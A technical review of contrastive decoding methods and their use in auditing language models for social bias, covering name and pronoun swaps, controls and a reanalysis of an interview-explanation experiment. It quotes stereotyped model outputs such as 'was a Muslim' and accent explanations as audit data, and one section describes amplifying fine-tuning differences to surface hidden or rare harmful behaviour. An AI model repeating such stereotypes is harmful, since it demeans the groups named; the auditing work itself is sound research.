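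Contrastive decoding depends on its plausibility constraint. Li and colleagues measured how closely generated text resembled human text using MAUVE, a score that is close to one for a good match. With GPT-2 XL as the expert, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.01 when they removed the constraint. A separate measure of lexical diversity rose to its maximum of 1.0, presumably because strings of unrelated tokens rarely repeat. A version of CID that used a log ratio instead of subtraction would need a similar safeguard.

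With the constraint in place, raters judged the contrastive text more coherent 2.6 times as often as they did text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws from the most probable tokens. The advantage in fluency was smaller. Later the same year, Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, asked four graders to compare contrastive decoding with contrastive search on 150 prompts. The graders preferred contrastive search about twice as often, although contrastive decoding had the better MAUVE scores. Contrastive search penalises tokens that resemble the preceding text too closely. It does this with one model and without comparing two predictions, so a second model was not necessary, at least for avoiding repetition.

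The results depend heavily on the choice of amateur. If both models are the same and are given the same text, all the scores are zero. Li and colleagues got the best results from the largest expert and the smallest amateur in a family. An even cruder amateur, which only counted three-word sequences, gave worse text because its mistakes no longer resembled the expert's. They also gave the amateur only the last token of the prompt, so the two models differed in context as well as size.

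### A softer version, and a test of prompts against models

The original score ignores how likely a token is once it has passed the constraint. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead start from the expert's probability and adjust it:

$$\tilde{p}(w) \propto p_E(w)\left(\frac{p_E(w)}{p_A(w)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The contrast strength β in this version works much like CID's λ. At β = 0 the output is the expert's own, and as β grows, the choice approaches the token with the largest ratio, which is the original rule. At β = 1 the formula is $p_E^2/p_A$. In terms of logits, the method computes $(1+\beta)$ times the expert's logit minus β times the amateur's, and several later methods use the same expression.

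On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 51.0% without contrast, 57.7% with a β of 0.25, and 44.6% with a β of 1. The method also slightly reduced accuracy on questions that only require recalling a fact. To test whether the plausibility constraint alone could explain the gains, O'Brien and Lewis kept the constraint and switched off the contrast. This improved single sampled answers, since the constraint removes unlikely tokens, but did not improve the majority answer over many samples.

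O'Brien and Lewis also tried replacing the small amateur model with the large model itself, given a "negative prompt" full of incorrect worked solutions. This contrast between prompts raised LLaMA-65B's score only from 51.0% to 52.0%, compared with 56.8% for the contrast between models at the same strength. The incorrect solutions did not weaken the model enough, as it still solved 41.3% of the problems with the negative prompt. CID, which O'Brien and Lewis describe as similar to negative prompting, has the same limitation, because a contrast can only amplify a difference that the second input creates.

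### Training the models to differ

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, had earlier used a contrast between models against toxicity. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 1.4 million harmless online comments and another on about 160,000 toxic ones. The harmless copy is the expert and the toxic copy the anti-expert. At each step, the program takes the logit of an untouched base model, $z$, and adds the difference between the other two:

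$$\tilde{z}(w) = z(w) + \alpha\left(z^{+}(w) - z^{-}(w)\right)$$

In DExperts, α is the contrast strength, and the toxicity experiments used α = 2.0. Before combining the logits, DExperts discards every token whose probability under the base model is too low. This protects against tokens such as "NetMessage", much as the plausibility constraint does.

The test used 10,000 harmless prompts with 25 continuations each. Plain GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts, and DExperts reduced this to about 13%. When Liu and colleagues dropped the expert and contrasted the base model directly with the anti-expert, the figure was 19%, and the text was much less fluent. They explain that online comments differ from general web text in many ways besides toxicity, and that comparing two models trained on comments cancels most of those differences. CID appends the same generated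 text to both inputs for a similar reason.

DExperts needs very little data. With an expert and anti-expert trained on text equivalent to about 650 comments, which took roughly three minutes on one graphics processor, it matched the strongest earlier method. It also needs only the base model's output. Liu and colleagues applied it to a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, which then returned the 100 most probable tokens, and cut the same measure of toxicity from about 52% to 11%. The experiment would not be possible with most of today's leading commercial models.

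### One model before and after training

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used contrasts between models for auditing. Companies continue to train their models after the main training run, and this can introduce behaviour that nobody intended and that appears too rarely for ordinary tests to catch. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposes a contrast for finding it. The idea is to compare the model after this extra training with the model before it and to exaggerate the change:

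$$\tilde{z}(w) = z_{\text{after}}(w) + \alpha\left(z_{\text{after}}(w) - z_{\text{before}}(w)\right)$$

Suppose the extra training has raised the probability of a token that begins a harmful reply from one in a million to one in ten thousand. An auditor would need to sample about 10,000 ordinary replies to see it once. With α = 1, the rule multiplies the new probability by its ratio to the old one, which is 100, so the token appears in about one reply in a hundred.

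CID's rule would miss this token because the rule barely changes the scores of rare words. The plausibility constraint would also hide the token. To find rare behaviour, an auditor has to use ratios, sample instead of decoding greedily, and accept some nonsensical results.

Two more recent methods use the same comparison. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* argues that earlier comparisons of a fine-tuned model with its base do not isolate the unusual differences that auditors look for. It introduces two methods, one of which amplifies differences in logits and does not require access to the model's weights. *Diff Mining* collects the tokens that fine-tuning has made more or less likely and treats them as a fingerprint of the training, which appears even on text unrelated to the subject of the fine-tuning.

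These methods are closer to CID in purpose than contrastive decoding or DExperts are. They hold the input fixed and change the model, so a tester can use them to find, for example, that a round of training made a model more hostile. To find out whether the model is more hostile to Ahmed than to John, the tester would also have to change the name.

### With and without the context

Another group of methods keeps both the model and the question and removes the information that the answer should depend on. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding for cases where a model ignores a document in its prompt. In their example, the document states that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina has won, LLaMA still answers "Two", because its training data predates the third victory. Context-aware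 decoding runs the model with and without the document and favours words that the document makes more likely:

$$\tilde{p}(w) \propto p(w \mid \text{document, question})\left(\frac{p(w \mid \text{document, question})}{p(w \mid \text{question})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

"Two" is a likely answer without the document, so the contrast lowers its score relative to "Three". The formula has the same form as that of O'Brien and Lewis, but the model's prediction without the document replaces the amateur model's prediction. Shi and colleagues set the contrast strength α to 0.5 for summaries and to 1 for questions where the document contradicts what the model has learned. On a benchmark of such questions, LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. Accuracy also rose on ordinary documents for every model except the two versions of FLAN-T5, which already did well and lost a few points. These were the only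 models in the study trained to follow instructions, and Shi and colleagues point out that FLAN-T5 had seen this dataset during training.

The same trade-off appears in current models. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) tested context-aware decoding on six instruction-trained models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The method raised the average score by 7.8 points on passages that contradict the model's knowledge. On passages that agree with that knowledge, it lowered the average score by 2.1 points and gave wrong answers to 7.1% of the questions that ordinary sampling had answered correctly. Pushing a model further from its background knowledge apparently does more harm than good when the model already reads the passage properly.

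Lee and colleagues trace part of the problem to the second prompt. A typical prompt contains both a passage and an instruction such as "Answer the question using the passage". Removing the passage means removing or rewording the instruction too, so the comparison mixes two changes. To separate their effects, they swapped in an unrelated passage in one run and told the model to ignore the passage in another. Swapping the passage changed the log-probabilities of the model's answers more than changing the instruction did, by a median factor of 22 across the six models. The instruction mattered mainly when the passage and the model's knowledge disagreed.

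Their method therefore runs three prompts and gives each contrast its own strength, 1.0 for the instruction and 0.5 for the passage. It gains 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. They compared it with several attempts to make context-aware decoding safer, including the method in Tao and Agrawal's *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), which is designed to prevent losses when the context is neutral. That method scored 3.8 points lower overall, barely above ordinary sampling, though the comparison was made by the developers of a competing method. Their measurement is more useful to an auditor using CID, because it shows that a perturbation that changes two things at once may mostly reveal the effect of one of them, and the output will not show which.

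#### Guidance by a missing or negative prompt

Classifier-free guidance goes further and removes the whole prompt. The technique comes from image generators, where it makes pictures follow their descriptions more closely. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it to text with the rule

$$\tilde{p}(w) \propto \frac{p(w \mid \text{prompt})^{\gamma}}{p(w)^{\gamma-1}}$$

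Ordinary decoding uses a guidance strength of γ = 1, and setting γ = 1 + β again gives the formula of O'Brien and Lewis. At γ = 1.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 73.6% to 81.3%. Its accuracy on factual trivia fell from 56.0% to 52.7%, and the larger LLaMA models also became less accurate on trivia. Sanchez and colleagues estimate that guidance improves a model about as much as doubling its size, but it also nearly doubles the computation per token.

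A user can replace the empty second prompt with a negative prompt that describes what to avoid, and the rule then moves the output away from it. In a blind test with the chatbot GPT4All, raters preferred the guided answers 75% of the time. With "Ahmed" in the main prompt and "John" in the negative one, the rule becomes a version of CID that uses ratios instead of differences.

#### Blurring an image

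Models that answer questions about pictures sometimes describe objects that aren't there. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, traced this partly to expectations learned from text. They showed a model a black banana and gradually covered the picture with random noise. As the noise increased, the probability of "black" fell and the model turned to the usual colours, yellow and green. Visual contrastive decoding uses the noisy picture to reveal these expectations and then subtracts them:

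$$\tilde{z}(w) = (1+\alpha)\,z(w \mid \text{clear image}) - \alpha\,z(w \mid \text{noisy image})$$

Leng and colleagues set the contrast strength to 1 and adopted the plausibility constraint with its fraction of 0.1. They reported gains of up to 7.4 points on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in a picture, but *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) disputes that the contrast reduces hallucinations.

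*Mask What Matters* (2026) replaces uniform noise with a more targeted perturbation, aligned to the objects in the picture. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) turns contrastive decoding into a tool for diagnosing where a model's answers stop being based on the image. Yona and colleagues made the same change of purpose when they adopted the Self-Debias formula.

### The rules side by side

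In the table, $p$ is the distribution that a method starts from and $p'$ is the one it moves away from. The formulas give a token's score before rescaling. β stands for the contrast strength in every method that uses ratios, even where the original paper uses a different letter.

| Method | What it contrasts | Score of a token | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CID | original and perturbed input | $p\,e^{\lambda(p-p')}$ | show the effect of the change |
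| Self-Debias | prompt and harmful version | $p\,e^{\lambda\min(0,\,p-p')}$ | less toxic and biased text |
| Contrastive decoding | large and small model | $p/p'$, plausible tokens only | less repetitive, more coherent text |
| Weighted contrastive decoding | large and small model | $p\,(p/p')^{\beta}$, plausible tokens only | better reasoning |
| DExperts | harmless ($p^{+}$) and toxic ($p^{-}$) model | $p\,(p^{+}/p^{-})^{\beta}$ | less toxic text |
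| Model-difference amplification | model after and before training | $p\,(p/p')^{\beta}$ | find rare behaviour |
| Context-aware decoding | question with and without document | $p\,(p/p')^{\beta}$ | answers faithful to the document |
| Classifier-free guidance | prompt and no prompt, or a negative one | $p\,(p/p')^{\beta}$ | text that follows the prompt |
| Visual contrastive decoding | clear and noisy image | $p\,(p/p')^{\beta}$, plausible tokens only | fewer invented objects |

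Most of the ratio methods differ only in where $p'$ comes from, so a programmer who has implemented one can turn it into another by changing the second input or the second model.

Two of these formulas give opposite answers for Ahmed and John:

| Next token | After "Ahmed" ($p$) | After "John" ($p'$) | $p/p'$ | $p^2/p'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nervous | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| late | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
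| accent | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 0.25 |

The original contrastive rule first applies the plausibility constraint. The top token has a probability of 0.40, so the threshold is 0.04, and all three words pass. The rule then picks the word with the largest ratio, "accent". The weighted rule with β = 1 picks "nervous" because its score also depends on each word's original probability. Even so, when sampling from only these three words, the weighted rule raises the probability of "accent" from 7% to 27%.

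In the weighted rule, "accent" also overtakes "nervous", at a β of about 1.25, but without the misleading stage at which CID outputs "late". A word that is equally likely for both men has a ratio of one and gains nothing, while "nervous", with a ratio of 0.95, loses very little. Other probabilities could still produce such a stage, but in this example the ratio separates the stereotype from the neutral word more clearly than the difference does.

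However, the constraint can hide bias from an audit. "Accent" passes it only narrowly. If "nervous" had a probability of 0.51 after "Ahmed" and 0.53 after "John", with the extra probability taken from the many rare tokens, the threshold would be 0.051 and the constraint would exclude "accent" at any strength, even though the model would be just as biased as before. CID would still produce "accent" at a λ of about 44.8.

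The original rule also has no setting for a weak contrast, which makes it a poor choice for an audit. It always returns the plausible token with the largest ratio, even if the two distributions are almost the same. Suppose the word with the largest ratio has probability 0.041 after one name and 0.040 after the other. The rule would output that word, and a reader might take it for a stereotype. CID at λ = 50 would multiply the word's probability by only 1.05 and normally leave the greedy answer unchanged.

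Yona and colleagues distinguish CID from contrastive explanations, which Jacovi and colleagues developed for text classifiers and Yin and Neubig for language models. These explain why a model favors one output over another for a single input. For the prompt about Ahmed, they would identify which words led the model to predict "nervous" rather than "late". CID compares the model's predictions for two different inputs and doesn't explain why the model made either prediction.

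## Choosing the perturbed input

CID shows how a model's predictions differ between two inputs, so the choice of the second input determines what a test measures. A tester who replaces "Ahmed" with "John" may want to study ethnicity, but the names also suggest different religions and nationalities, and one is probably more common in the training text than the other. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call any such edit a "compound treatment", a term from causal inference, because it changes some incidental wording along with the attribute of interest. A higher λ amplifies the effects of the incidental wording as well as those of the attribute.

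Testers have four main ways to build the perturbed input. They can swap a name or pronoun, replace a group word with a counterpart from a list, replace the word with a neutral token, or, for images, alter the model's internal representation of the picture.

### Swapping a name or pronoun

A pronoun swap signals sex clearly and changes little of the sentence. Its main risk is bad grammar. "Her" corresponds to "his" in "her interview" but to "him" in "they interviewed her", so a program that always replaces "her" with the same word will produce some ungrammatical sentences. The model's predictions may then change because of the error instead of the person's sex.

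Names can signal ethnicity as well as sex, and real job applications contain them. Yona and colleagues used common names from three countries in their prompts about a software developer and changed the pronouns to match. They kept the rest of the sentence fixed, but a name carries several signals at once. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models fill a blank with one of two first names and collected 300,000 answers. The models preferred names that were older, more popular, white and less stereotypically male. Gender had the largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race. If a tester picks two names to represent two races and one happens to be old-fashioned, the result could mostly reflect age.

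Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, asked ten volunteers what they inferred from the 30 names in the audit. The volunteers identified the intended race every time. They also judged Black-associated names to be lower-status in 56% of ratings and White-associated names in none, and they judged Hispanic-associated names to be foreign-born in 95% of ratings. Morla and colleagues therefore do not attribute any result for the Hispanic names to race. The ten volunteers, recruited by the researchers, are a small and unrepresentative group, but four language models made similar associations to varying degrees. One model rated 93% of the Black-associated names as lower-status, while Qwen rated none of them that way. The same names may therefore test race and class together in one model and something closer to race alone in another.

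A name can also prompt associations with religion. A common GPT-2 explanation for why a man with an Egyptian name failed his interview was that he "was a Muslim", although the prompt did not mention religion. Such associations do not always affect decisions, however. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a model may link a surname with high status without favouring that surname in a later choice.

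Names also differ in how the model's tokenizer splits them into tokens, which a human reader would not notice. "Emily" may be a single token and "Emilee" two. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) checked 12 tokenizers on 7,469 common names. Of the names associated with White people, 47.2% were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black people. When race and sex were combined, the share ranged from 64.8% for White men to 12.1% for Black women. Differences in frequency and length explained only part of the gap. Among the 60 names in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), those that split into several tokens are also mostly Asian, Black or Hispanic.

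To test whether token count matters inside a model, Nayeem and Rafiei paired single-token names with two- or three-token names of the same race and sex and of similar frequency and length. In the middle layers of three small models, the single-token names shifted about 2.7 percentage points of probability towards adjectives such as "excellent" in a prompt about a fellowship. They also made "worried" more likely in a medical prompt, so they did not simply make the tone more positive. By the final layer, the fellowship effect had weakened, and the effects for hiring and medicine had reversed. CID uses only the final predictions, so a difference in token count could push its results in either direction. The matching does not prove that tokenization caused these effects, because nobody knows how often each name appeared in each model's training data.

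### Replacing a group word from a list

Some prompts contain words that name a group directly, such as "woman" or "Muslim". CAFIE, a debiasing method from *All Should Be Equal in the Eyes of Language Models* (Banerjee, Java and colleagues, 2023), looks these words up in lists sorted by group and replaces them with words from another group, such as "man" or "guy" for "woman". The rest of the sentence stays the same, and the new word carries less information about class or age than a name does.

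The lists are never complete, and CAFIE cannot change a word that is not on them. Many words also have no exact counterpart. "Guy" is more casual than "woman", and nothing in Islam corresponds closely to "baptism". One of the sample groups contains both "Judaism" and "Jewish", so the program could replace a noun with an adjective unless it checks the grammar.

Banerjee and colleagues tested how much the construction matters, using GPT-2 Large and StereoSet, a benchmark that offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated way to complete each text. They measured the results with a combined score for fairness and language ability:

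$$\text{ICAT} = L \times \frac{\min(S,\,100-S)}{50}$$

$L$ is the percentage of cases where the model prefers a meaningful completion to the unrelated one, and $S$ is the percentage where it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype. A perfect model scores 100, and a model that always chooses the stereotype scores zero.

| How the program built the second input | ICAT |
|---|---|
| counterpart from the list | 69.97 |
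| random religion-related word | 68.30 |
| counterfactual written by the model itself | 47.48 |

These results are for religion according to the text, but for gender according to the table's caption. Religion is more likely, because the same table gives the list method a score of 77.32 on gender.

The list scored less than two points higher than a random religion word, and Banerjee and colleagues give no margin of error. Careful pairing may therefore matter little for reducing bias, perhaps because almost any word for another religion has different associations. It matters more in an audit, where someone has to interpret the contrast. Letting the model write its own counterfactual gave a worse result than leaving its predictions uncorrected. The uncorrected scores for GPT-2 Large imply an ICAT of about 62 for religion, if its language ability there matches its overall average.

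GPT-2 Large writes poorly, so this last result is weak evidence about current models. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 paraphrase medical prompts while changing a set percentage of the tokens, which is a much harder task. But even a capable model could introduce its own stereotypes into the second input. The contrast would then partly measure the effect of the rewriting, so anyone using CID should compare the two texts before running it.

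### Masking the group word

In *COFT*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) replace the group word with a neutral placeholder. In "Police stopped a Latino driver for a broken taillight", the placeholder replaces "Latino" and every other word stays. They prefer this to deleting the word because deletion changes the sentence structure and shifts all later words, which affects how the model relates words to each other. They also prefer it to swapping in another group because, if "Latino" became "white", a difference in the predictions could come from a stereotype about either group.

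COFT also matches token counts. If "Middle Eastern" takes up two tokens, COFT replaces it with two placeholders, so every later token has the same position in both inputs. CID accepts inputs of different lengths, so a tester doesn't have to match token counts, but doing so removes an accidental difference between the inputs and has no downside.

Masking fails when the masked word is essential to the sentence's meaning. With "Jewish" masked, "The Jewish holiday begins at sundown" no longer specifies which holiday is meant. In "Maria parked. She bought coffee", masking the name leaves "She" with no clear antecedent, and the pronoun still reveals the person's sex. Fayyazi and colleagues let users exempt essential words or add a hint such as "(a holiday)". They also tried "a person" and "someone" as placeholders and report similar results.

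A more basic problem is that a model may assume an identity for a person whose identity is unspecified. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to guess a user's race from prompts with no racial cue. LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B output "White" for nearly all of the prompts, whereas GPT-5.2 usually output "Unknown". If a placeholder also defaults to White, contrasting "Black" with it amounts to contrasting Black with White, while contrasting "White" with it shows almost no difference. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that the model has stereotypes only about Black people.

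### Shifting an internal representation

Because a photograph has no words to swap, a tester can instead change the vectors that the model converts it into. The tester shifts these vectors towards the typical values for another group, along a direction learned from examples, and leaves the photograph and the question unchanged. But the direction may include anything that goes with the group in those examples, such as clothing or background, and the tester can't check for this by looking at the altered vectors.

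Evidence from text suggests this danger is real. In *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025) shifted the representations of men's biographies towards those of women and used a second model to turn the results back into text. Readers took 86% of the edited biographies to be about women, up from 10% before the edit. In one of them, a Florida lawyer named Barry Wax became "Ms. Wax", and the practice now included family law, which the original did not mention. A stronger shift added child custody. Across the edited biographies, "maternal" and "domestic" became more typical, and "enterprise" and "hardware" less so.

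If a tester contrasted the original lawyer with the shifted one, a difference in predictions about family law could come from the edit alone. An image direction learned from group averages has the same weakness, though the size of the problem for images is uncertain because Avitan and colleagues worked with text. They also found that turning representations back into text made the text simpler and more predictable, even without a shift. A fair test therefore compares a shifted biography with an unshifted reconstruction rather than the original.

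### Clues that remain after the edit

All four constructions leave other clues about the person in place. Some are obvious, like the women's college mentioned earlier, but often they are not. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research on nine open-weight models in which the prose of résumés still revealed demographic identity after identifying details were removed. It also cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone.

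A clue that appears in both inputs cannot cause a difference between the two runs, but it can mask one that the changed detail would otherwise cause. To measure the effect of the college or the dialect, the tester has to change that detail between the inputs.

Tonneau and colleagues did this with 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice, signalling the user's group in one of four ways: a name, African American English, an earlier chat, or an explicit statement. Changing the type of signal affected the models' answers more than changing the group did. The shifts in answers correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users signalled in the same way, but at only 0.66 between different signals for the same group. In 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender, a test with a single type of signal contradicted the majority of signals about which group did better.

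Asking a model to guess the user's group would not reveal all of these effects. OLMo2-7B never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its answers changed more with dialect than any other model's did. Part of the effect may come from the wording, since the dialect version rewrites the whole request and lowers its reading level. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic signals and reporting each separately.

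### More than two groups

CAFIE's gender lists cover only men and women. Adding groups is easy in principle, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. Six groups form 15 pairs, which require 30 CID texts for each prompt and value of λ, even with only one name per group.

The choice of comparison group also affects which words the contrast raises. Suppose "strict" has a probability of 0.12 after "the Muslim family", 0.11 after "the Jewish family" and 0.02 after "the Christian family". Contrasting the first input with the third raises the word a lot, but contrasting it with the second hardly raises it. A tester can avoid relying on one comparison by averaging the other groups' distributions and using the average as $p'$, which gives a difference of 0.055 for "strict". But an average can hide a strong contrast with one particular group, so the individual comparisons are worth keeping.

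Comparing more groups also produces larger differences by chance. Morla and colleagues prove that if there is no real disparity and the noise follows a normal distribution, the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two repeated runs. In an earlier draft, they had interpreted a measured ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias.

Bias can also depend on a combination of attributes. Suppose "aggressive" has a probability of 0.06 for Black women, 0.02 for Black men and 0.04 for White people of either sex. The average for each race is 0.04, so a test of race alone would show no difference. Testing each combination separately avoids this problem, as long as the tester changes one attribute at a time. Replacing "Jamal" with "Emily", for example, changes both race and sex. Where possible, Morla and colleagues use the same surnames for men and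 women of the same race, so that only the first name changes when they compare the sexes.

### Controls

Before comparing groups, a tester should run the same prompt twice. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) repeated 500 emergency-room cases with Gemini 3 Flash at a temperature of zero, and 0.4% of the urgency ratings changed. They also excluded cases such as pregnancy and prostate complaints, where changing the patient's sex would make no medical sense.

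Their study also compared changing both the name and the stated sex with changing only the stated sex. With DeepSeek-V3.1, changing both lowered the urgency for the female version 2.15 times as often as for the male version. When only the stated sex changed, the ratio was 1.57. For Gemini 3 Flash, the ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.00, so the imbalance appeared only when the name changed too. A weakness of this control is that it creates unusual patients, such as a man named Keisha.

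Another condition replaced "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", a name from the same group. This control is particularly useful for CID. The table adds invented numbers for a second Arabic name to the earlier interview example.

| Next token | Ahmed | Omar | John |
|---|---|---|---|
| nervous | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| late | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| accent | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| all others together | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

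Contrasting Ahmed with John produces "accent" when λ is above 44.8, and contrasting Ahmed with Omar produces it when λ is above 59.7. An auditor who ran only the first contrast at λ = 60 would attribute "accent" to ethnicity, although the difference between the two Arabic names is three quarters as large. To show group bias, a tester needs to find larger differences between groups than within them, across many names matched for frequency and token count.

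A harmless rewording shows how sensitive the model is to any edit. When Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. The rewording should be about as large as the edit under test, because larger rewordings can change more answers. In one medical task, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when it altered 60%. Even if the rewording and the tested edit change equally many answers, the model may still be biased, because changes that all favour one group are more serious than the same number in random directions.

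An edit that inserts a word can be compared with one that inserts an irrelevant word. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) added "White", "Black" or the irrelevant word "standing" to the same inputs. Across five models, "Black" raised the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 0.102 and "White" raised it by 0.025, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008. Merely adding a word therefore does not explain the effect of "Black".

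Finally, a tester needs to know that the procedure detects real differences and doesn't report false ones. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" Two Llama models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases. The researchers then asked the same question after making the patient one year older, which should have no effect. For the smaller model, four of their five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth showed a barely significant one.

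## What the original experiments found

Yona and colleagues tested CID on flan-T5-large (780 million parameters), a version of Google's T5 trained to follow instructions, and GPT2-large (774 million parameters). Both models were small even in 2023. In one experiment, they looked for bias in the models' explanations of a failed job interview. In the other, they used λ to measure how strongly different kinds of edits to the input affect flan-T5. We can't infer much about current models from either result, but together they are still the main evidence on how well the method works.

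### The interview experiment

A typical prompt is "Ahmed, a software developer, failed his interview at a major tech company because he", and the model supplies the reason. Yona and colleagues took the ten most common male and the ten most common female names in the United States, Mexico and Egypt from Wikipedia. To compare two groups, they paired every name in one with every name in the other, for 100 pairs. They ran CID in both directions at strengths of 0, 10 and 50.

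Human raters judged an explanation biased if it rested on the person's origin, race, colour, religion, disability, sex, family status, birthplace, culture, language or appearance. This list is based on employment anti-discrimination law. The table gives the share of explanations that the raters agreed were biased.

| Model | Explanations for | Contrasted with | λ = 0 | λ = 10 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
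| T5 | Egyptian men | US men | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| T5 | Mexican men | US men | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| T5 | US women | US men | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| T5 | US men | any of these three groups | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 | any of these three groups | US men | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 | US men | Egyptian men | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 | US men | Mexican men | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| GPT-2 | US men | US women | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.34 |

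The T5 results support the method better, because contrastive decoding revealed explanations about accents that greedy decoding did not. With greedy decoding, T5 usually explained that the man "was too short", for both Egyptian and US names. With contrastive decoding at λ = 10, the explanations for Egyptian men included "had an unremarkable accent" in 10 of the 100 pairs and "had an unnatural accent" in another 4. In the same comparison, the explanations for US men were almost all "was too nervous" (84) or "failed the test" (13).

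T5's explanations for Mexican men also included an unnatural accent (6 pairs) and a peanut allergy (8 pairs). At λ = 50, its explanation in three pairs was that the man had not been cleared of drug-related charges. Drug charges are not on the raters' list, but the explanation matches a familiar stereotype of Mexicans.

The outputs for US men and women also differ in a way the list doesn't cover. At λ = 50, T5 mostly gave personal traits for the men, such as "was too lazy" (33) and "was too short" (30). For the women, it described mistakes, most often "failed to bring her laptop to work" (25). The biased shares here are only 0.00 and 0.10, so the table alone doesn't show this pattern.

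GPT-2's explanations differed by group even without contrastive decoding. Its greedy explanation was "was a Muslim" for eight of the ten Egyptian names, "was Muslim" for another and "was black" for the last. For nine of the ten US women, it was "was a woman". CID added little here, since all 100 explanations for Egyptian men were "was Muslim" at both strengths. CID was more informative about US men. When the comparison group was US women, "was gay" appeared in 57 pairs at λ = 10, although it was not among the ordinary explanations listed for that comparison.

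Yona and colleagues conclude that T5 is the fairer of the two models, but that CID brings out stereotypes about the minority group. They add that the results are consistent across different combinations of groups. They list names for Mexican and Egyptian women but report no results for them.

### Why the biased share can fall as λ rises

The share for Egyptian men in T5 rises from 0.10 to 0.45 and then drops to 0.36. For US men in GPT-2, it falls from 1.00 to zero. Because λ changes only the decoding, neither drop means the model has become less biased.

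CID favors words that distinguish one input from the other, offensive or not. GPT-2 ordinarily gave "was too fat" as the explanation for most US men. A stronger contrast with Egyptian men replaced this with complaints such as "didn't know how to write a good code review", presumably because the model associates coding more closely with the US names. In T5, the explanations for Egyptian men at λ = 50 included "was not qualified for the job" (10) and several versions of failing an exam (25 in all). These explanations also distinguish the groups, but the raters' list does not cover them.

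The biased share at a high λ is therefore a poor measure of how biased a model is. At λ = 50, GPT-2's shares are 1.00 for Egyptian men and 0.00 for US men, the largest possible gap, but in ordinary output both are 1.00. There, the groups differ in the kind of bias, religion for one and body weight for the other, and an auditor can find this difference by reading the explanations.

### Too fat and too short

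The comparison between the models depends on what counts as appearance. The raters must have counted "was too fat" as biased, since GPT-2's share for US men was 1.00. But they must not have counted "was too short", since T5's share was zero even though that was its ordinary explanation for nine of the ten US men. Yona and colleagues do not explain the distinction or report how many raters there were and how often the raters disagreed.

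If height counted as appearance, T5's share under ordinary decoding would be 0.90 for both US and Egyptian men, not far from GPT-2's. The share for Egyptian men would fall as λ increased, from 0.90 to 0.57 and 0.39. T5 would no longer look much fairer than GPT-2, and contrastive decoding would no longer appear to uncover bias that ordinary decoding had hidden.

Part of the finding still holds after this change. At λ = 10, the explanations for US men contrasted with Egyptian men hardly ever mention height, so the share for US men would still be at most 0.03, against 0.57 for Egyptian men. Accents also still appear for only one of the two groups.

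Yona and colleagues expected some disagreement of this kind. They caution that the numbers depend on who makes the judgements, so they printed the common explanations word for word, with counts. This is a strength of the paper because other people can check the classification.

### A hundred pairs from twenty names

At λ = 0 the second input has no effect, so each name has one fixed answer that appears in all ten of its pairs, and the hundred pairs amount to a sample of only ten names for Egyptian men. The 0.10 for that group therefore comes from a single name, for which T5 answered "had an unprofessional appearance". If exactly one of the twenty names produces such an answer, there is an even chance that it will be Egyptian.

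With contrastive decoding, the ten pairs that share a name can produce different answers, but they are still not independent. At λ = 10, the "unremarkable accent" appears ten times. One Egyptian name could have produced it against all ten US names, or several names could have contributed. The counts are not broken down by name, so we can't tell whether T5 associates accents with Egyptian men in general or with one or two of these names.

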